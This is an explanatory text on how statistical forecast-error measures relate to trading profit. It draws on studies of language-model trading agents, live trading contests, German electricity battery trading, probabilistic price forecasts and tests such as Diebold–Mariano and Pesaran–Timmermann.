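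Hiding names works only if the model can't guess them. Zhu and colleagues gave ten models the disguised price data and asked them to identify the company. The best one included the right company in its five guesses 10.2% of the time. News is much harder to disguise. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, commercial models identified the company behind masked news in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. One of these models forecast no better when shown the real names. This suggests that its results didn't come from recognizing companies, though the paper doesn't treat this as proof.

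### Market exposure and luck in trading agents

Zhu and colleagues then let ten models trade with hidden names from January 2024 to April 2026, while the index rose 37%. Five models beat the index. To see why, they split each model's return into three parts: the general rise in the market, the return on styles such as momentum and high volatility, and the remainder, which they attributed to picking particular shares. The results below are for four of the ten models, averaged over repeated runs.

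| Model | Market | Style | Share selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% | +70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% | +51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% | +36.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% | −23.7% |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection return above zero, and it was barely positive. The gains came from owning shares in a rising market and favouring styles that did well, much as the 12,000-feature model's profit came from momentum. The models' results differed mostly because some were so bad at selection. The four worst also traded the most, with yearly turnover of 73 to 101 times their portfolio, against 14 to 44 times for the others, so trading costs may be part of the reason.

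Wang reached the same conclusion in a larger test on American shares, with 91 runs by six models in a rising market, a falling one and the crash and recovery of 2020. After adjustment for exposure to the market and three style factors, no run had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. This alone is weak evidence against skill, because the typical standard error for one run was 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% would have been significant. In a finer test of individual decisions, Wang replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same industry on the same day, 1,000 times over. The models' trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

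Wang also ran the same model several times on the same dates, changing only the random seed. Two such runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst of the six models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run of each isn't enough to rank most of them.

Repeating a trading test with different random seeds measures the luck that varies between runs, but not the luck of the period traded. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 ± 0.22 over 20 seeds for a system of four language-model agents that traded with hidden names in the first seven months of 2025. The 0.22 is the spread between runs, which all traded the same seven months. By Lo's formula, the standard error from having only seven months of returns is about 1.3, so the ratio isn't significantly above zero. Over a longer period, the system did well in volatile markets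 and less well in steadily rising ones.

### Contests with real money

Live contests remove the risk of leakage, because the prices being forecast aren't known yet, and they include real trading costs. However, they are short and can't be rerun.

In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in late 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 for about two and a half weeks. The results ranged from a gain of about 22% to a loss of about 63%. Borrowing can quickly produce gaps this wide. If an unskilled trader holds three times their capital in an asset with a volatility of 50% a year, their return over 17 days has a standard deviation of about 32%. The best of six such traders betting independently would gain about 40% on average, so the winner's 22% is no evidence of skill.

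*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer contest on the prediction market Kalshi. Six models started with $10,000 each and traded for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. They made 2,916 trades, and all six lost money.

| Model | Trades | Return to February 14 | Return after February 14 | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
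| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% |

The models' ranking in the second period was almost the reverse of that in the first, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. With only six models, this could be chance, but it gives no reason to expect the winner of one month to win the next.

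The contest is less informative than its trade count suggests. Only 700 positions had settled by the end, about 117 per model. If each was an independent bet on a 50-cent contract, a model's average profit would have to be 18% of its stake to be significantly above zero. Detecting an average profit of 5% would take more than 1,500 settled bets.

All six models lost money in both periods, which is more informative than their ranking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues value each position at the bid, and the spread was often 2 to 5 cents on a contract worth at most a dollar. The losses therefore show that the models couldn't cover their trading costs, but they don't show that the forecasts were worthless.

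The same six models traded on Polymarket, another prediction market, starting February 9 and lost only 1.1% on average. They chose their own markets there and made far fewer trades, 481 in all. The early version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets, the highest rate in the contest, but lost 1.85%. It made only 18 trades, and a trader with a high win rate can lose money because the win rate needed to break even on a contract equals its price.

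## Forecast error and trading profit in electricity markets

An electricity market allows price forecasts to be tested every day, unlike a trading contest. In Germany, an auction at noon sets the price for each hour of the following day. These prices can differ enormously because storing electricity is expensive. They fall around midday, when solar output is high, and rise with demand in the evening. On one Sunday afternoon in July 2023, the price fell to −500 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh), so producers were paying customers to take their power.

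A grid battery makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Its operator must submit orders before the auction and so needs a price forecast. The profit is easy to calculate. Buyers and sellers trade at the same auction price, so there is no bid-ask spread. A small battery doesn't move the price, and it ends each day empty, so its profit depends little on whether prices rise or fall overall. After the auction, anyone can work out what the battery would have earned with a perfect forecast.

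### One day with three forecasts

Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, assume a battery that loses 2% of the energy when charging and 3% when discharging, and costs 11.63 euros per MWh to run in each direction. The profit from one MWh is then

$$0.97\,P_{\text{sell}} - \frac{P_{\text{buy}}}{0.98} - 23.26$$

In this invented example, three forecasters, X, Y and Z, predict prices in euros per MWh for a day with only six hours of trading.

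| Hour | Actual price | X forecasts | Y forecasts | Z forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | 60 | 90 | 48 | 70 |
| 8:00 | 95 | 125 | 108 | 86 |
| 13:00 | 40 | 70 | 52 | 65 |
| 16:00 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 75 |
| 19:00 | 120 | 150 | 106 | 90 |
| 22:00 | 85 | 115 | 85 | 80 |

The operator picks the pair of hours with the highest forecast profit, buying before selling.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
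| MAE | 30 | 8.5 | 14 |
| RMSE | 30 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Buys at, sells at | 13:00, 19:00 | 3:00, 8:00 | 13:00, 19:00 |
| Forecast profit | 50.8 | 32.5 | −2.3 |
| Actual profit if the operator trades | 52.3 | 7.7 | 52.3 |

A battery trading on forecast X earns as much as it would with a perfect forecast, even though X is wrong by 30 euros in every hour. The battery buys and sells the same power, so having the same error in both hours almost cancels out. Forecast Y is never wrong by more than 14 euros, but it puts the two cheapest hours in the wrong order, and also the two most expensive, which reduces the battery's profit by 85%.

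Forecast Z ranks the hours correctly by price but understates the price differences between them. An operator who trades every day earns 52.3 euros using Z, while one who trades only when the forecast profit is positive does not trade and earns nothing. Profit therefore depends on the forecast order of the hours and the forecast price gap between the two chosen hours, and hardly at all on the average error.

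### Scores that follow the shape of the day

Maciejowska and colleagues describe two forecasts that both have an RMSE of 10 and an MAE of 9, yet one earns 24.68 euros and the other 0.16. To see how general this is, they built 192 forecasts of German prices for 2020–2024 by varying the data and settings of a linear regression, a small neural network and a regression that selects its own inputs. They then simulated trading once a day on each forecast with two batteries, one that charges fully in an hour and one that takes three.

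They then correlated each forecast's profit with six measures of its quality. Besides RMSE and MAE, these were:

- how alike the errors are within a day, which would be perfect for X
- the rank correlation between forecast and actual prices over the day's 24 hours
- the hour deviation, which is how many hours the forecast's cheapest and dearest hours are from the true ones
- the price deviation, which is how much worse the actual prices are in the forecast's cheapest and dearest hours than in the true ones

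The table gives the strength of each measure's rank correlation with profit, averaged over rolling one-year windows. It omits the signs because low errors and a high rank correlation are both good.

| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Likeness of errors | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Hour deviation | 0.76 | 0.84 |
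| Price deviation | 0.96 | 0.90 |

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of the field, recommends linear measures such as MAE over squared ones such as RMSE, because profits usually depend linearly on prices. In these results, MAE does no better than RMSE. Both compare each hour's forecast with that hour's price, while the battery's profit depends on comparing prices across hours.

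For a one-hour battery, price deviation is almost the same as lost profit, which makes its 0.96 less impressive. It equals the day's full price range minus the price gap between the two hours that the forecast picked. Y's price deviation is 45 euros, and Y earns 44.6 euros less than X. Rank correlation is more independent of profit but less reliable. Y's is 0.89 even though Y loses most of the profit, and for the one-hour battery the measure's link with profit had weakened to 0.26 by the end of 2024.

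The hour deviation also became a poor indicator of profit. As solar power grew, German prices began to dip twice a day, at night and at midday. A forecast that picks the wrong dip can be twelve hours off yet reduce profit very little. For the one-hour battery, the hour deviation's correlation with profit fell from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year.

The choice of forecast made a moderate difference to profit. In 2022, the one-hour battery earned 134 euros a day per MWh with the best forecast, 116 with the worst, and 143 with perfect foresight.

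### The most accurate forecast and the most profitable one

Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested a method called ARHNN. It fits a linear model only to the past days that most resemble the day it is forecasting, then averages several such forecasts. They compared it with six other ways of choosing the past data, in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024. Each cycle of a simulated battery cost 50 euros, and the battery traded only when the gap between the forecast prices for two hours, after energy losses, was at least that much.

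ARHNN had the lowest RMSE in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and year. It never had the highest total profit. It had the highest profit per trade twice, and the highest Sharpe ratio twice, once in a tie. (Their Sharpe ratio leaves out days without a trade.)

Adding up the four years gives a less dramatic picture:

| Market | ARHNN | Best of the other six | Plain two-year window | Perfect foresight |
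|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €57,918 | €58,282 | €55,331 | €74,106 |
| Spain | €11,250 | €11,707 | €9,573 | €20,500 |
| New England | $2,938 | $2,864 | $2,424 | $6,852 |

The plain two-year window, which fits the model to all of the last 728 days, had the highest RMSE in 11 of the 12 cases and earned the least in all three markets. ARHNN's profit was within 1% of the best method's in Germany and within 4% in Spain. In New England it earned the most overall, though not in any single year. Accuracy therefore helped identify the least profitable method, but it couldn't identify the most profitable one because the profits were so close that a few days could change their order.

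### Training a model for the trade

If errors don't measure what the battery needs, a modeller can change what the model learns to minimise. Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, fitted the same kinds of regression to German prices with several loss functions, including squared error, absolute error and a new one for the price difference between two hours:

$$\text{mean}\left(|y - \hat y| + \max(0,\,-3y\hat y)\right)$$

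Here $y$ is the actual difference and $\hat y$ the forecast, both on a standardised scale. The second term is zero when the two have the same sign. With a forecast of 1, an actual difference of 3 gives a loss of 2, while an actual difference of −1 gives a loss of 2 + 3 = 5, although the absolute error is 2 in both cases. The loss therefore penalises errors more heavily when they would lead to buying in the more expensive hour.

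From 2021 to 2024, this directional loss was among the best in profit per trade and Sharpe ratio more consistently than squared or absolute error. In 2022, however, when prices were extremely high and volatile, the model trained on squared error earned the largest total profit.

The results also depended on the assumed cost of a battery cycle. At 100 euros per cycle, models that seldom traded earned the most in most years, and even the best model barely made a profit in 2021 and 2023. With no cycle cost, the models that traded most earned the most. Total profit therefore partly measures how well a model's trading frequency happens to suit the battery's cycle cost.

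Profit per trade is a flawed measure because an imperfect model can score higher than a perfect forecast, as some models did in 2021. Suppose a cycle costs 100 euros and the rule is to trade whenever the forecast gap exceeds 50 euros. If the actual gap is 55 euros, a perfect forecast leads to a trade that loses 45 euros. A model that wrongly forecasts a gap of 49 euros avoids that trade and so has a higher average profit per trade.

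### An intraday study where errors did matter

After the day-ahead auction, German electricity trades continuously until shortly before delivery. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal, 2026) simulates batteries in this market for 2023 and 2024 using every order on the exchange. The baseline strategy uses no forecast. It makes the most profitable pair of trades currently available and later switches to different hours if that adds to the profit.

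The forecasting version adds imaginary orders at the forecast prices, so the battery can wait for a better price. In a small example, the baseline buys electricity for one hour at 27 euros, sells for another at 63, and then gains 1 euro by switching to a third hour, for a total profit of 37 euros. The forecasting version also buys at 27, but because the forecast selling price is higher, it waits, sells at 66 and makes 39 euros.

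Forecasts raised profits by up to 27% for two-hour batteries and 42% for four-hour ones, but lowered them for one-hour batteries. Profits were lower on days with larger forecast errors. They were also lower when forecasts changed a lot from one update to the next, because reversing trades costs money.

This seems to contradict the day-ahead studies, but the comparisons differ. Hirsch and colleagues point out that they correlated errors with profits day by day, while Maciejowska and colleagues and Serafin and Nitka calculated one error and one profit per forecaster over a long period. A daily correlation shows that poor forecasts cost money, but not which forecaster to choose, because a difficult day raises everyone's errors.

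The intraday study also covered a much wider range of forecasters, including simple averages of past prices and a perfect forecast, whereas Serafin and Nitka's seven methods all used the same linear model. Accuracy is much more useful for separating good forecasts from bad ones than for ranking several good ones.

The intraday battery also uses the forecasts differently. It places orders at the forecast prices, so their level matters. If X's forecasts were 30 euros too high there, the battery's sell orders would not be filled. The same error did not reduce X's profit in the day-ahead auction.

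### How limit orders reward exaggerated uncertainty

The day-ahead forecasts discussed so far give a single figure for each price or price difference, whereas probabilistic forecasts give a range of possible prices. In 2024, *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* found no earlier study that linked the statistical and economic performance of probabilistic electricity price forecasts, although researchers had already been using battery profits to compare them. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) examined whether those profits reward honest forecasting.

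The most popular method works with quantiles, the prices that the forecaster thinks the market will stay below with a given probability:

1. Use the median forecasts to pick the cheapest hour for buying and the dearest for selling.
2. Choose a number α, say 0.25.
3. Place a limit order to buy at the (1 − α) quantile for the cheap hour. With α = 0.25, the forecaster expects the price to be low enough 75% of the time.
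4. Place a limit order to sell at the α quantile for the dear hour.

In Hirsch and Ziel's simplified version, either both orders go through or neither does. Leaving out energy losses, the average profit is

$$\Pr(\text{both go through}) \times E\left[P_{\text{sell}} - P_{\text{buy}} \mid \text{both go through}\right]$$

An overdispersed forecast, which overstates the uncertainty, raises the buying limit and lowers the selling limit. More trades go through, but the extra trades have higher buying prices or lower selling prices, which reduces the average profit per trade. Hirsch and Ziel prove that both effects occur, and which one is larger depends on the prices and on α.

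One of their simulated cases has an average price of 50 euros in the cheap hour and 100 in the dear one. Both prices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and they are independent. With α = 0.25, this is what a trader earns from forecasts that have the right averages but state different amounts of uncertainty:

| Stated standard deviation | Both orders go through | Average profit when they do | Average profit a day |
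|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too low) | 40% | €61.9 | €24.7 |
| 10 (true) | 56% | €58.5 | €32.9 |
| 20 (too high) | 83% | €53.5 | €44.5 |
| 30 (too high) | 96% | €51.1 | €48.9 |

A forecaster who reports the true uncertainty earns a third less than one who reports three times that uncertainty, because the price limits based on the true uncertainty make the battery miss some profitable days. For example, if the cheap hour costs 58 euros and the expensive hour 95, the buying limit of 56.7 euros prevents a trade that would have made 37 euros.

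Understating is sometimes more profitable than exaggerating. Suppose the average prices are 90 and 100 and the standard deviation is 20, so many trades would lose money. With α = 0.1, the honest forecast earns 14.4 euros a day, and one that understates the standard deviation by a third earns 15.4. In both cases the most profitable forecast is false, so profit is not a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimises on average by reporting what it believes.

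The method also handles the correlation between hourly prices badly. Electricity prices tend to rise and fall together across the day, which makes the gap between two hours steadier and should suit a battery. But the limit orders need a low price in one hour and a high price in the other, which happens less often when prices move together. In Hirsch and Ziel's simulations, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 reduced both the number of trades and the profit.

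### Why a full optimisation still separates forecasts weakly

A better trader would use a joint forecast of all 24 prices, which Hirsch and Ziel represent by many simulated days. The optimiser calculates what every possible schedule would earn on each simulated day and chooses the schedule with the highest average profit. A cautious trader can instead maximise conditional value at risk, the average result on the worst days, such as the worst tenth.

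If the trader maximises average profit, no false forecast can beat the true one on average, but many can equal it, because the optimiser uses the forecast only to choose hours. For a one-hour battery, any forecast that gets the cheapest and most expensive hours right leads to the same trade, whatever it predicts for the other 22 prices. X's forecasts were an example.

Forecast errors can also cancel out when estimating risk. Suppose the buying and selling prices each have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the gap between them is 400 + 400 − 2 × 0.5 × 20 × 20 = 400. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the prices are independent, with a standard deviation of 14.1 each, also gets about 200 + 200 = 400. This forecaster would judge the trade as risky as someone with the correct forecast would, despite being wrong about the standard deviation in each hour and the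 correlation between the prices.

A ranking of forecasts by profit can change with the battery. A forecast that gives the best schedule for a one-hour battery may do badly for a four-hour battery, whose schedule depends on ordering many more hours correctly by price. Hirsch and Ziel accept that someone who owns one battery and never plans to change it can reasonably rank forecasts by profit alone.

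### What happened on German data

The case study uses seven models to trade a 10 MWh battery in the German day-ahead market from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. The table shows five of them. The energy score measures the quality of the joint forecast for all 24 hours, and lower is better. The last column is for a cautious trader who maximises the average result over the worst tenth of days. It gives the share of days on which the result fell below a level that, according to the model's forecast, it should fall below only 10% of the time.

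| Model | MAE | Energy score | Days below the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random days from the past | 69.8 | 291 | 6–7% |
| Last week's prices plus past errors | 34.5 | 161 | 40–43% |
| Linear model, resampled past errors | 16.2 | 79 | 32–33% |
| Linear model, normal errors | 16.3 | 77 | 22–23% |
| Full distribution for each hour, with links between hours | 14.7 | 63 | 16–19% |

When the trader maximised average profit, the models that forecast a full distribution for each hour earned the most, in line with their scores. This supports the idea that accuracy and profit rank forecasters similarly when the forecasters differ enough in quality.

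The rankings by forecast error and by profit differed when the trader was cautious. The linear model with resampled errors earned the most, both for the worst tenth and for the worst quarter of days. But it badly underestimated its risks. Nearly a third of days fell below a level that its forecasts put only one day in ten below, so part of the profit came from risks that the trader had asked to avoid. Drawing random days from the past gave the highest MAE but surprisingly high Sharpe ratios, because the forecasts were so uncertain that the battery traded very cautiously and made small, steady profits.

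Hirsch and Ziel wanted a check that such effects couldn't distort, so they used every model to forecast the risk of each model's chosen schedule. The full-distribution models forecast the risk best, even for schedules that other models had chosen, so the linear model's higher profits were not a sign of better forecasts. The check covers only the hours in which the schedules trade.

Limiting the battery to one purchase and one sale a day, as many studies do, also changed the results. The limit makes no difference to a trader who maximises the average profit of a one-hour battery, but a cautious trader gains from spreading trades over several hours. Allowing up to 24 orders raised cautious traders' profits, and one of the biggest gains came with the simple model that uses random days from the past. The limit had understated how well this model could do and overstated the benefit of modelling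 the links between hours.

The quantile method was less harmful on real data than in the simulations. The full-distribution models also had the highest total profits with this method. But for some values of α the linear models earned more per MWh traded, so a researcher could have reported either group as the best by choosing α and the profit measure.

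## What statistical error measures are still good for

The owner of one battery can rank price forecasts by the battery's profit, because the trading rule is fixed. Researchers comparing models that forecast share prices usually have no fixed rule, so profit depends partly on choices unrelated to the models. Merchant and colleagues measured how much those choices affect profit, and their results are the strongest argument for keeping statistical measures.

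### One set of forecasts, 2,448 ways to trade

They tested 18 models on 32 months drawn from 2008–2025, and ran each model's 15-minute forecasts through the 2,448 combinations of trading choices described earlier. The combinations cover six levels of trading cost, with 408 combinations at each level. The trader pays from 0% of the quoted bid-ask spread (every trade at the midpoint) to 100%, depending on the level.

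The second column shows the correlation between a model's IC and its average Sharpe ratio across all set-ups at that cost. The third shows the typical correlation within a single set-up. The last two show how much the yearly Sharpe ratio moves when only one choice changes.

| Share of spread paid | IC and average Sharpe ratio | IC and Sharpe ratio in one set-up | Effect of how often to rebalance | Effect of which shares to trade |
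|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.49 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.41 | 11.9 | 6.1 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 17.2 | 9.1 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 24.7 | 13.3 |

Each set-up affects a model's Sharpe ratio in its own way, and averaging over 408 set-ups removes most of these effects. Without trading costs, the average then depends almost entirely on the quality of the ranking, which the IC measures without a backtest. Merchant and colleagues therefore use the IC as their main score and trading results as a check. They add that in an efficient market, a forecast based only on prices and volumes could contain real information and still not earn enough to cover the spread. A negative net profit would then hide the differences between models.

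The case is weaker at realistic costs. An earlier study cited in the paper found that traders pay between 55% and 88% of the quoted spread, depending on how they route their orders. At full cost, the correlation is 0.46, but it comes from only 18 models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.76. The IC doesn't account for how often a forecast changes or how expensive the shares it ranks highest are to trade, and both matter more as costs rise.

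Many researchers would put profit first. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) starts from the observation that better predictions do not always lead to better decisions. *Predictive Evaluation of Econometric Forecasting Models in Commodity Futures Markets* (Zeng and Swanson) forecasts four futures prices one to five days ahead. Models that assume related prices return to a stable relationship after drifting apart had smaller squared errors only at the shorter horizons, but did better on trading profit at every horizon.

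The information coefficient (IC) is more useful than net profit for choosing a model that other people will use in ways nobody has decided yet. A trader with a settled rule and known costs should instead look at the net profit from that rule, because the IC is a poor guide within a single set-up.

### Testing whether one forecaster's errors are smaller

The usual test for comparing two forecasters' errors is the Diebold–Mariano test, named after two econometricians. For each period, the analyst subtracts one forecaster's loss (for example, its squared error) from the other's. If $\bar d$ is the average difference over $T$ periods, the statistic is

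$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{LRV/T}}, \qquad LRV = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k}\gamma_k$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The covariances are there because a forecaster that does well one week may do well the next for the same reason, and counting both weeks in full would overstate the evidence.

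In the ten-day example, forecaster C's MSE is 0.35 lower than B's. The daily differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 1.59, so the statistic, ignoring the covariances, is 0.70. This is too small to show that C is the better forecaster.

Sitaula and Opitz used the test on forecasts of the S&P 500's closing level. The no-change forecast, which repeats the last close, had an RMSE of 53.16 index points, compared with 54.63 for the best linear model and an average of 54.06 for the best single-layer neural network. In the test over 966 days, even averages of many neural networks did not differ significantly in accuracy from the no-change forecast. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) similarly found that large pretrained models were in most cases not significantly more accurate than a forecast of zero return.

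If a model forecasts the next 20 days' return every day, consecutive forecasts overlap by 19 days, so their errors are correlated and the normal approximation makes differences in accuracy look too significant. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) handles correlated errors by averaging the loss differences within each test month and testing the monthly averages, which are nearly uncorrelated.

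The test also fails for rare events. Suppose two forecasters each give a range that the price should leave on only one day in 1,000. Scores for such ranges usually penalize width and add a large penalty for each miss. With 250 days of data, there is a 78% chance of no miss, in which case the forecaster with the narrower range scores better every day. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that when the expected number of misses is small, the test almost always finds one forecaster significantly better, regardless of which is really better. An option seller's Sharpe ratio has the same problem before the first crash.

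Statistical measures can detect skill sooner than profit can because they use more of the data. A portfolio that buys the top tenth of shares and shorts the bottom tenth ignores four fifths of the forecasts, while the IC uses all of them. If returns are normal and independent across shares, the portfolio needs a record about 1.6 times as long to give equally strong evidence of the same skill. This advantage is largest when the trading rule ignores many forecasts. It nearly disappears when positions are proportional to the forecasts, because profit then depends on the same products of forecast and return as the IC.

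Both kinds of score vary greatly with the test period. When Merchant and colleagues trained the same model with ten random seeds and tested it in ten months, the month accounted for 97% of the variation in the IC for returns. Scores from different months therefore can't be used to compare two models. Subtracting an untrained network's score in the same month removed much of this variation.

### Testing calls of up and down

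The Pesaran–Timmermann test checks whether a forecaster's hit rate is higher than luck would produce, given how often the price rose and how often the forecaster said "up". If the price rises in a share $y$ of periods and the forecaster says "up" in a share $x$, unrelated calls would be right with probability

$$p^* = yx + (1-y)(1-x)$$

The test divides the gap between the actual hit rate and $p^*$ by its standard error. The gap equals $2y(1-y)$ times the Kuipers score.

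The earlier example of 100 weeks had 60 rises of 1% and 40 falls of 2%. This is how the test rates its two forecasters:

| | Says "buy" in 82 weeks | Says "buy" in 28 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 66% | 60% |
| Hit rate expected from luck | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| Test statistic | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Profit | −2% | +16% |

The cautious forecaster has the lower hit rate but the stronger evidence of skill, so the test ranks the two forecasters in the same order as their profits. Both results are significant even though one of the forecasters loses money, because the test ignores the size of the moves. It also can't assess forecaster A, which always predicts "up", because A's expected and actual hit rates are both 70% and the standard error is zero.

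The hit rate ignores the size of price moves, which is an advantage when a forecaster's skill doesn't depend on size. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time on moves of every size needs about 384 trading days for a statistically significant hit rate, but about 600 for a significant profit, because the varying size of the gains and losses adds noise. If the forecaster is better at predicting big moves, a test on profit may reach significance sooner.

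### Bias, scale and overconfidence

A profit figure can show that something is wrong with a forecaster, but seldom what. Regressing returns on forecasts separates two common faults:

$$r_t = a + b f_t + \text{error}$$

Forecasts with no bias and the right scale give $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. For B in the ten-day example, $a$ is 0.39 and $b$ is 0.55, so B's forecasts are too low on average and nearly twice as spread out as they should be. The standard error of $b$ is 0.09, so $b$ is five standard errors below 1. Ten days of data were therefore enough to detect B's scaling error, but not to show skill from its profit, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

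This matters only to a trader whose position size depends on the forecast. For the earlier trader, who subtracts a variance penalty from expected profit, the table gives the value of forecasts that are a fixed multiple of the true expected return $\mu$. The Sharpe ratio before costs and the IC are the same in all four rows.

| Forecast | Value to this trader, with a perfect forecast as 100 |
|---|---|
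| Half of $\mu$ | 75 |
| $\mu$ | 100 |
| Twice $\mu$ | 0 |
| Three times $\mu$ | −300 |

Exaggeration costs far more than caution, so someone who is unsure of the right scale should shrink the forecasts.

For probability forecasts, the equivalent check is calibration. The analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability and checks how often the event happened in each group. If the price rose in only 70% of the cases where a model gave a 90% chance of a rise, the model is overconfident. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score penalise overconfidence directly, whereas the battery examples showed that overconfidence can increase profit.

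### Volatility and spreads

Some forecasts don't produce a profit directly. A volatility forecast helps a trader decide how much to hold, and a spread forecast helps decide whether a trade is worth making. Volatility and the spread are much easier to forecast than returns. Merchant and colleagues' best model for returns was trained to forecast all three, and its IC was 0.031 for returns, 0.094 for changes in volatility and 0.25 for changes in the spread. Google's pretrained TimesFM 3.0 matched it on volatility with no training on these data, but had a lower IC for returns (0.023).

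Wade (2026), in *Do Better Volatility Forecasts Lead to Better Portfolios?*, forecast the weekly volatility of 465 S&P 500 shares. The simplest model, HAR, is a linear regression on each share's own volatility over the past 5, 21 and 63 days. LSTM is a neural network that also models each share separately. The graph networks add information from related shares, identified by correlation, industry or whether one share's past returns help to predict another's. The versions below also use market-wide inputs such as credit spreads.

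The test covered 103 weeks in 2024 and 2025. The portfolio columns show results after costs of 10 bp for a minimum-variance portfolio, which uses the forecasts to find the combination of holdings with the lowest expected volatility.

| Model | MSE | Rank IC | Portfolio volatility | Weekly turnover | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.0329 | 0.405 | 9.9% | 101% | 0.64 |
| LSTM | 0.0324 | 0.429 | 11.0% | 59% | 0.56 |
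| Graph by correlation | 0.0298 | 0.426 | 10.5% | 67% | 0.79 |
| Graph by industry | 0.0315 | 0.428 | 10.4% | 41% | 0.98 |
| Average of three graphs | 0.0316 | 0.438 | 10.9% | 36% | 0.91 |

In the table, the lowest MSE, the best ranking and the best Sharpe ratio belong to three different models, and Wade concludes that these are related but separate goals. The Sharpe ratio is also a doubtful measure here. The portfolio is meant to have low volatility, and HAR achieved the lowest of any model despite having one of the highest errors. Its Sharpe ratio was lower because its forecasts changed a lot. At 10 bp, its turnover cost about 5.3% a year, against 2.1% for the industry graph, which explains about four fifths of the difference in their returns. The gap in Sharpe ratios is also only about one standard error, even if the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.9.

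Other ways of using the same forecasts gave different results. Weighting shares by the inverse of their forecast volatility never beat holding equal amounts of everything. Buying the least volatile fifth of shares and shorting the most volatile fifth lost money with every model, because many volatile technology shares rose strongly. Portfolios that aimed for 10% volatility ended up with 5–6%, so there was a scaling error somewhere in turning forecasts into positions. Comparing forecast and actual volatility for the whole portfolio can reveal this kind of mistake, which an MSE for individual shares can't.

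### Training on errors or on decisions

A modeller can minimise squared error and pass the forecasts to a separate trading rule, or train the model on the results of the trades. Researchers call the second approach decision-focused learning. Its usual loss is regret, the difference between what the best possible portfolio would have earned and what the portfolio built on the forecasts earned, both measured by the trader's own objective:

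$$\text{regret} = U(w^*(r);\, r) - U(w^*(\hat r);\, r)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the forecast, $r$ is the actual return, $w^*(\cdot)$ is the portfolio the optimiser chooses for given returns, and $U$ is the objective. A large forecast error causes no regret if it leaves the portfolio unchanged, while a small error that reverses the ranking of two shares may cause a lot.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows mathematically that training a model on the decision works better when the model cannot represent the true relationship, because it can then make its unavoidable errors where they do least harm. If the model can represent that relationship and there are enough data, estimating the relationship first and then optimizing the decision gives lower regret. Models of returns are almost certainly wrong, which favours training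 on the decision, but return data are also very noisy, and training on regret discards some of the information in them.

Other objectives use the Sharpe ratio itself. *DeePM* (2026) trains a network to choose positions with the highest Sharpe ratio after costs. Over a window of fixed length, this is the same as maximising the t-statistic of the average return. The ratio normally needs a whole window of returns, so John Moody and Matthew Saffell used a differential Sharpe ratio, which gives the model credit after each period. If $A$ and $B$ are running averages of past returns and squared returns, the credit for a return $R$ is

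$$D = \frac{B\,(R - A) - \tfrac{1}{2}A\,(R^2 - B)}{(B - A^2)^{3/2}}$$

The credit for a small additional return is proportional to $B - AR$, so it shrinks as the return $R$ grows. For a strategy that averages 1% a month with a standard deviation of 3%, the credit becomes negative once a month's return exceeds 10%. A model trained this way learns to avoid very large gains because the Sharpe ratio penalizes them.

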